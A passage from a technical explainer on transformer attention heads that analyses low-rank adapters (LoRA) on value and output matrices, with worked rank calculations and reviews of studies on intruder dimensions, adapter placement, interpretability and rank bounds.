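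| Training cost | Can train on one position at a time | 800 million tokens, and eight times the layer's parameters | 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model itself trained on |
| Model size reached | At least 8 billion parameters | At least 8 billion parameters | 67 million parameters |

Parameter decomposition has the strictest test of faithfulness, but the test takes a lot of compute. Each training step also includes several rounds of adversarial search, so the number of tokens understates the compute used.

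Replacements trained to match one layer at a time can work less well together than they do alone. Bushnaq and colleagues trained sparse replacements for the MLPs of their small model, each with the other layers unmodified. A single replacement raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, but all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. The MLP pieces from parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42, whether they replaced one MLP or all four. An equivalent comparison for attention layers would show whether low-rank sparse attention has the same problem. For models with billions of parameters, researchers have shown only the two methods that need less compute to be practical.

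### Values that are legible by design

*Legible-by-Construction* proposes changing the model so that its values need less interpretation afterwards. It passes every value coordinate through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so the head writes

W_O Σ_j A_ij σ(W_V x_j)

Each coordinate then acts as a detector for some feature of the source token. A rotation of the values before the sigmoid can no longer be undone exactly after it, so the coordinates have fixed meanings. However, no single matrix W_OV describes the head any more, and the eigenvalues and singular directions of W_OV lose their usual interpretation.

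Extra training penalties push each detector to respond to few contexts and to give values near 0 or 1. W_O remains unrestricted. An earlier design forced each head to write in terms of vocabulary tokens, and its values collapsed to constants because the head could reduce the loss simply by promoting common words. With the sigmoid, 44% to 62% of value coordinates became selective detectors across five designs with 125 million parameters, rising to 70% to 95% in the deepest layers.

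Each design was trained only once, and performed about as well as an ordinary model on three language benchmarks. The exception was the design that applies the sigmoid in every head, which had a higher perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This gap was largest with only the penalty for responding to many contexts and smaller with both penalties. Training diverged for some models with mostly sigmoid heads and a few ordinary ones.

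## Low-rank adapters on value and output matrices

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrower task, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an added product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually much smaller than m and n, and the constant α scales the update. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

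*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning for each pass over the same text. LoRA also saves memory, because the optimiser stores its running statistics only for A and B. One server can hold adapters for many tasks alongside a single copy of the base model.

### The change in one head

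Developers usually adapt the stacked value matrix and the stacked output matrix of a whole layer. All the heads then share A_V, while B_V splits into blocks of rows, one per head. For the output matrix it is the other way round: the heads share B_O, and A_O splits into blocks of columns. With α/r folded into B_V and B_O, one head's value-output matrix becomes

(W_O + B_O A_O)(W_V + B_V A_V)

where B_V and A_O now stand for that head's blocks. Subtracting the original W_O W_V gives the change:

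ΔW_OV = W_O B_V A_V + B_O A_O (W_V + B_V A_V)

The first term has rank at most r_V and the second at most r_O, so the change has rank at most r_V + r_O.

A value adapter lets the head read r_V new directions, the rows of A_V, but the head still writes only where it could before, because W_O comes last in that term. An output adapter lets the head write r_O new directions, the columns of B_O, but its only input is the head's values.

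The small head from the first section, with W_V = (1, 0, 2) and W_O = (0, 1, 1), shows both restrictions. Let the value adapter have A_V = (0, 1, 0) and B_V = 1, and let the output adapter have A_O = 1 and B_O = (1, 0, 0).

| Adapters | W_V | W_O | Write from (1, 0, 0) | Write from (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Value | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
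| Output | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Both | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The head can read information it didn't read before and write it in a new direction only if it has both adapters. This ability comes from the product B_O A_O B_V A_V in the formula.

With both adapters, the change in the small head's W_OV is

```
          | 1  1  2 |
ΔW_OV  =  | 0  1  0 |
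          | 0  1  0 |
```

which has rank 2, although the new W_OV still has rank 1. Adapters change which directions a head uses, but they cannot raise the limit of d_head. The head therefore loses something for what it gains. Before the value adapter it wrote (0, 1, 1) from the source (1, −1, 0), and afterwards it writes nothing from it.

Now take a layer with d_model = 4,096, 32 heads of width 128, and adapters of rank 16 on both matrices. Each head's W_OV changes by a matrix of rank at most 32. Each adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, so the two have 262,144, compared with 33.5 million in the frozen value and output matrices. Across the layer, the asymmetry between the two adapters is larger than in a single head:

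| | Value adapter alone | Output adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that one head's change reads | 16 | 16 |
| Directions that all heads' changes read | 16 | Up to 512 |
| Directions that one head's change writes | 16 | 16 |
| Directions that all heads' changes write | Up to 512 | 16 |

The 512 is 32 heads times 16 directions. A value adapter gives every head the same 16 readings of the source, but each head's own block of B_V determines how it uses them. With grouped-query attention, heads that share a value matrix also share that block, so a value adapter changes their values in the same way. An output adapter can still treat them differently.

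Rewriting W_V and W_O without changing their product, W_OV, does not affect these limits. For example, if W_V doubles and W_O halves, doubling B_V gives the same change in W_OV as before. But the gradients at the start of training differ, so fine-tuning two equivalent copies of a model with LoRA could give different results.

An adapter's factors B and A are also not unique, since BN and N⁻¹A have the same product for any invertible N. *Beyond Higher Rank* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) factors the adapter as Q_B P Q_A, much like the shortcut for a head's SVD. The rows of Q_A are r perpendicular read directions, the columns of Q_B are r perpendicular write directions, and P is an r × r matrix that connects them.

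They argue that using the same P for every token limits an adapter independently of its rank. Their variant, TopLoRA, uses BΣ_xA, where Σ_x is a diagonal matrix that a small extra network computes from the token's vector. On RoBERTa-base, with adapters on the query and value matrices, TopLoRA at rank 8 averaged 84.14 on the GLUE language tasks. Ordinary LoRA averaged 82.55 at rank 8 and 83.60 at rank 32, where it has more than twice as many parameters as TopLoRA at rank 8. In a value matrix, Σ_x depends on the source token, so a head with this adapter no longer has a single W_OV for all tokens.

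### Low-rank heads and low-rank updates

A pretrained head's W_OV has low rank because the architecture makes d_head smaller than d_model, whereas a LoRA update has low rank because the developer chose a small r. Full fine-tuning could also produce an update that is close to low rank, but that would be a finding about training.

A head's W_OV can have low rank without the weight updates having low rank, and vice versa. Full fine-tuning can change the stacked 4,096 × 4,096 value matrix by a full-rank update, and each head's W_OV would still have rank at most 128. The change in one head's W_OV would have rank at most 256 whatever the training data, since it is the difference between two matrices of rank at most 128. LoRA, meanwhile, can add a rank-1 update to a full-rank MLP matrix.

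The original case for LoRA rested on the hypothesis that useful updates have low rank. Earlier work had suggested this by finding that training a small number of parameters could achieve 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) tested LoRA on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning but better preserved performance on other tasks.

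HackerNoon's *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA’s Effectiveness in Model Training* reprints measurements of the full updates in Llama-2-7b. Even after the first 0.25 billion tokens of code, capturing 90% of an update's variance took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank. The number of directions grew with more data and was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

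Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't generally produce low-rank updates, but it is harder to tell whether the high rank is necessary. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1. Capturing 90% of the sum of the squared singular values takes 891 directions, yet the first direction alone might account for most of the improvement on the task.

Experiments that restrict the rank are a better test, and their results depend on the amount of data. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate for each setting. On small to medium instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters learned equally fast at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This is compatible with Biderman and colleagues' results, because their larger datasets would exceed the capacity of a small adapter.

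In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each complete answer, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines had expected this. If each answer provides about one bit of information, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide 320,000 bits, fewer than the roughly 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. The one-bit estimate applies to the simple algorithms they used, and other ways of training from rewards might extract more information from each answer.

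### New singular directions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the weights differently even when they perform equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the write directions from the SVD of each weight matrix before and after training. They call a direction of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

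LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA on code or mathematics had intruders among their ten strongest directions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, where a direction counts as new quite easily. In the mathematics tests, LoRA at rank 2,048 looked like full fine-tuning. The intruders' singular values grew gradually during training while their directions changed. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

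An intruder can be a direction that the original matrix could already write. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 lies in the space spanned by four perpendicular axes, but its cosine with each axis is only 0.5. With 4,096 axes, the corresponding cosine is 1/64. A square matrix of full rank can already write in every direction, so an intruder there is a new, strong combination of existing directions.

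The difference is greater for a single head. A random direction in a stream of width 4,096 has only about 3% of its squared length inside a head's 128-dimensional write subspace, so an output adapter that adds such a direction lets the head write in a direction almost entirely outside its old subspace. A value adapter can change the singular directions of W_OV only within the old write subspace.

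Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders in individual weight matrices and added them up over the model, so the totals don't show how many were in W_O. An intruder in W_V is not a direction of the residual stream, because the write directions of W_V are combinations of value coordinates. Applying their definition of an intruder to each head's W_OV would put all the directions in the stream's coordinates.

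The intruders affect behavior. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the intruders' singular values after training and found that the models recovered much of their ability to predict text like that used in pretraining, with little loss on the new task. Shrinking other singular directions did not have this benefit. When they trained models on several tasks in sequence, the LoRA models accumulated intruders and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

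On single tasks, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy. But some choices of α and learning rate reversed this result. The models that generalised best had the fewest intruders. The effective rank of the update did not explain these differences, so an adapter's rank is not enough to predict what the adapter will damage.

### Which matrices to adapt

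"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" applied adapters to attention matrices, most often the query and value matrices, and left the MLPs frozen. Many later projects did the same. The choice of query and value matrices was based on comparisons among attention matrices, so it isn't evidence that attention is a better place for adapters than the MLPs.

Thinking Machines compared adapters on attention with adapters on MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Adapting only the MLPs worked much better than adapting only attention, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit. In Llama, attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128 even though they had slightly more parameters (about 0.25 billion against 0.24 billion), so parameter count does not explain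 the difference.

Their tentative explanation uses a theory of small weight updates. How much training on one token changes the prediction of another depends on the dot product of the two tokens' gradients. That dot product is a sum over all weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute the most. Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLPs, so LoRA would resemble full fine-tuning only if it covered them. Giving attention adapters a higher rank wouldn't compensate, because the argument depends on the size of the frozen matrices.

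Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, reached a similar conclusion by removing adapters after training. They put a rank-1 adapter on each of the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained the adapters on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1.

| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
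|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model. When Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters, performance fell but stayed above that of the base model. Removing all the MLP adapters reduced performance much more, and on one of the three tests the model scored below the base model. The adapters on the MLPs' gate matrices had the largest effects on average.

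These removals measure how much the trained model depends on each group of adapters, not how well either group could do if trained alone. The attention adapters had learned to work with the MLP adapters. Training only attention adapters might have produced a different solution, though the Thinking Machines results suggest that it would still do worse.

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four instruction datasets. They then intervened on one component at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top next token changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6%. Value adapters accounted for about 46% of the attention share, and query and key adapters for about 27% each.

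But none of the MLPs in this model had adapters, so all of the change starts in the three attention matrices. The 58.4% measures how much of the effect passes through the frozen MLPs, which respond to what the adapted heads write. In a further experiment that supports this reading, Zuo and colleagues replaced one block's output with its output from a run without adapters, kept the rest of the adapted model, and again found that MLPs carry part of the effect. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 46% by 41.6% and conclude that value adapters cause only 19% of the change.

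Query and key adapters together account for 54%, so changes to where heads attend matter slightly more in total than changes to what they move. The 54% may be somewhat too high, because the attention score contains a term that is present only when both the query and key are updated. Removing either adapter removes that term, so the measurement can count it twice.

The studies are compatible once their questions are separated:

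| Study | Matrices with adapters | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Attention, MLPs or both | Which adapters train best? | Those on MLPs |
| Ward and colleagues | All seven in every layer | Which trained adapters does the model need most? | Those on MLPs |
| Zuo and colleagues | Query, key and value | Which blocks carry the effect of attention adapters? | Both, with the larger share in frozen MLPs |
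| Zuo and colleagues | Query, key and value | Which attention adapter matters most? | The value adapter |

The first row is the most relevant to someone choosing where to put adapters. If memory or another constraint limits adapters to attention, the last row supports choosing the value matrix, but only over the query and key matrices. Zuo and colleagues did not adapt W_O, and Thinking Machines did not test the four attention matrices separately. An experiment comparing value and output adapters with query and key adapters, using the same number of parameters, would be more informative about the OV circuit than either study.

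The results on depth are less consistent. In Ward and colleagues' model, removing adapters had the largest effects in middle and late layers, especially layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 of 64. Zuo and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in early layers. The two studies used different models, tasks and interventions, so there is no reason to expect the same layers to matter most in both.

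Zuo and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on the task. The top seven of 24 layers overlapped by 39.5% on average between tasks (shared layers divided by all layers in either set). This means that about four of the seven were shared, always including the model's first three layers. They therefore chose layers before training, by zeroing blocks of the base model and measuring the effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters in 8 of the 28 layers reached 59.1% on commonsense tasks, compared with 56.9% for adapters in every layer.

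### Interpreting what adapters write

A rank-1 adapter is the easiest kind to interpret, because its factors are fixed apart from their sign and scale. On the value matrix, it computes a single number a · x_j at each source, where a is its read direction. Each head h then adds

Σ_j A_ij (a · x_j) W_O^h b^h

to the stream, where b^h is the head's block of the adapter's other factor. A rank-1 adapter on the output matrix instead computes one number from all the heads' mixed values and writes it along one direction. It is therefore a unit that spans the heads of a layer by construction.

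Ward and colleagues recorded these numbers for all 448 adapters in their model and had a language model describe the texts where each was largest. It classified 22% of the adapters as having a single clear meaning, such as one that responded to "Wait" in the model's reasoning. This share was about the same as for the base model's MLP neurons. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers together, and 62% of its features had a single clear meaning. Steering the model along individual adapter directions gave inconclusive results, and noticeable effects often required more than 50 times the usual strength. The labels therefore describe when an adapter is active, but not yet what effect its write has.

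At higher ranks, one can study how adapters change the residual stream. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) ran the same text through Gemma-2-9B with and without adapters of rank 4 to 32 on all four attention matrices, subtracted one residual stream vector from the other, and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. Prasanth K concludes that adapters introduce features that autoencoders trained on the base model mostly miss, which would be a problem for anyone who uses those autoencoders to check a fine-tuned model for safety.

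By layer 38, the difference includes the outputs of the adapters in all earlier layers and the responses of every frozen MLP and head to them, although the paper describes it as BAx, the output of one adapter. Its average length grew about 18-fold between layer 5 and layer 38. Even within one layer, a rank-4 value adapter can make 16 heads write in up to 64 new combinations of directions, and changes in attention can affect everything the heads write. We would therefore expect low-rank adapters to produce a difference that varies in every dimension of the stream.

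The main evidence for new features comes from comparing directions. For each feature of the new autoencoders, Prasanth K found the most similar of 16,384 features from the base model's autoencoder. The average cosine of these best matches was about 0.071. The paper compares this with 0, the expected cosine for a single pair of random directions, but the expected cosine for the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions is about 0.067.

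The typical new feature is thus about as similar to the base model's features as a random direction would be. Adapters that write in unrelated directions could produce this result. Features that never activated during the autoencoder's training could also produce it, because they would keep their random starting directions. Reporting the cosines only for features that activate regularly would distinguish these explanations.

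Comparing whole subspaces gives a similar result. The 256 main directions of the two dictionaries were at an average angle of 73.7 degrees, slightly less than the angle of about 77 degrees expected between two random subspaces of that size.

Reconstruction errors seem to give stronger support, but the comparison puts the base model's autoencoders at a disadvantage. Their errors were larger than the differences themselves, which is worse than outputting zero, while the new autoencoders had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on unseen text. However, the base model's autoencoders were trained to reconstruct complete stream vectors, and they add a constant vector to every output. When the input is a small difference, that constant can dominate even if the dictionary contains the right directions. A fairer test would reconstruct the adapted and unadapted streams separately and check whether the error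 rises with the adapters.

Adapters can also be used to find where a model stores an ability. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) train rank-2 adapters so that Llama-3.2-1B favors neither right nor wrong answers on one task, while a penalty keeps the adapters' outputs small on general text. They then treat the size of the product BA in each matrix as a measure of how strongly that matrix encodes the ability.

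They report that this removes abilities selectively, and they infer that abilities have a low-rank structure. But removing an ability may require much less rank than the ability itself. On the task with names, for example, Merullo and colleagues changed which name GPT-2 small avoids by moving along a single channel, although the complete circuit involves many heads. The size of BA is also an unreliable measure for W_V or W_O alone, because it depends on how W_OV is split between the two matrices.

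### Bounds on the rank an adapter needs

Developers usually choose the rank by trying several values, but they can't tell from a bad result whether the adapter was too small or just hard to train. In *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, Conangla Planes (2026) separates these causes by asking how well the best possible adapter of rank r could reproduce a known target. The main theorems cover an update to the query matrix of one head, and extensions cover a query update shared by several heads and simultaneous updates to queries and keys. The error is always the KL divergence between the target's attention pattern and the adapted head's pattern.

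The singular values of the target update alone do not determine this error, because, as with a head's channels, even a strong direction has no effect if the inputs have no component along it. Conangla Planes therefore weights the target update Δ by the queries and keys that occur on the task:

D = G^½ Δ Σ^½

Here Σ describes how much the inputs to the query matrix vary in each direction, and G does the same for the keys. Let T_r be the sum of the squared singular values of D after the first r. The best achievable error is at most the smaller of T_r/4 and √(2T_r). Under further assumptions there is a lower bound of the same form, but it can be very loose. With plausible constants and a smallest attention weight of 0.01, the two bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000.

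Value and output adapters are outside these results, because they change what a head writes and leave its own attention pattern alone. For a value adapter on a single head, the corresponding question is easier. With the attention weights fixed, the head's write is linear in W_V, so there is no softmax to account for. Let s = Σ_j A_ij x_j be the mixture of sources that the head attends to, and let C be the average of s sᵀ over the task. The smallest average squared error in the head's write, for a target update Δ_V and an adapter of rank r, is

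Σ_{k>r} σ_k², where σ_k are the singular values of W_O Δ_V C^½

The formula follows from the standard result that truncating the SVD gives the best low-rank approximation. It is exact rather than a pair of bounds, and it doesn't depend on how W_V and W_O split the product. For a whole layer, the heads must share the r directions of A_V, so the shared adapter's error is at least the sum of the smallest errors the heads could achieve with separate adapters. Like the bounds for attention, the formula covers only the head, not the effect on the model's prediction.
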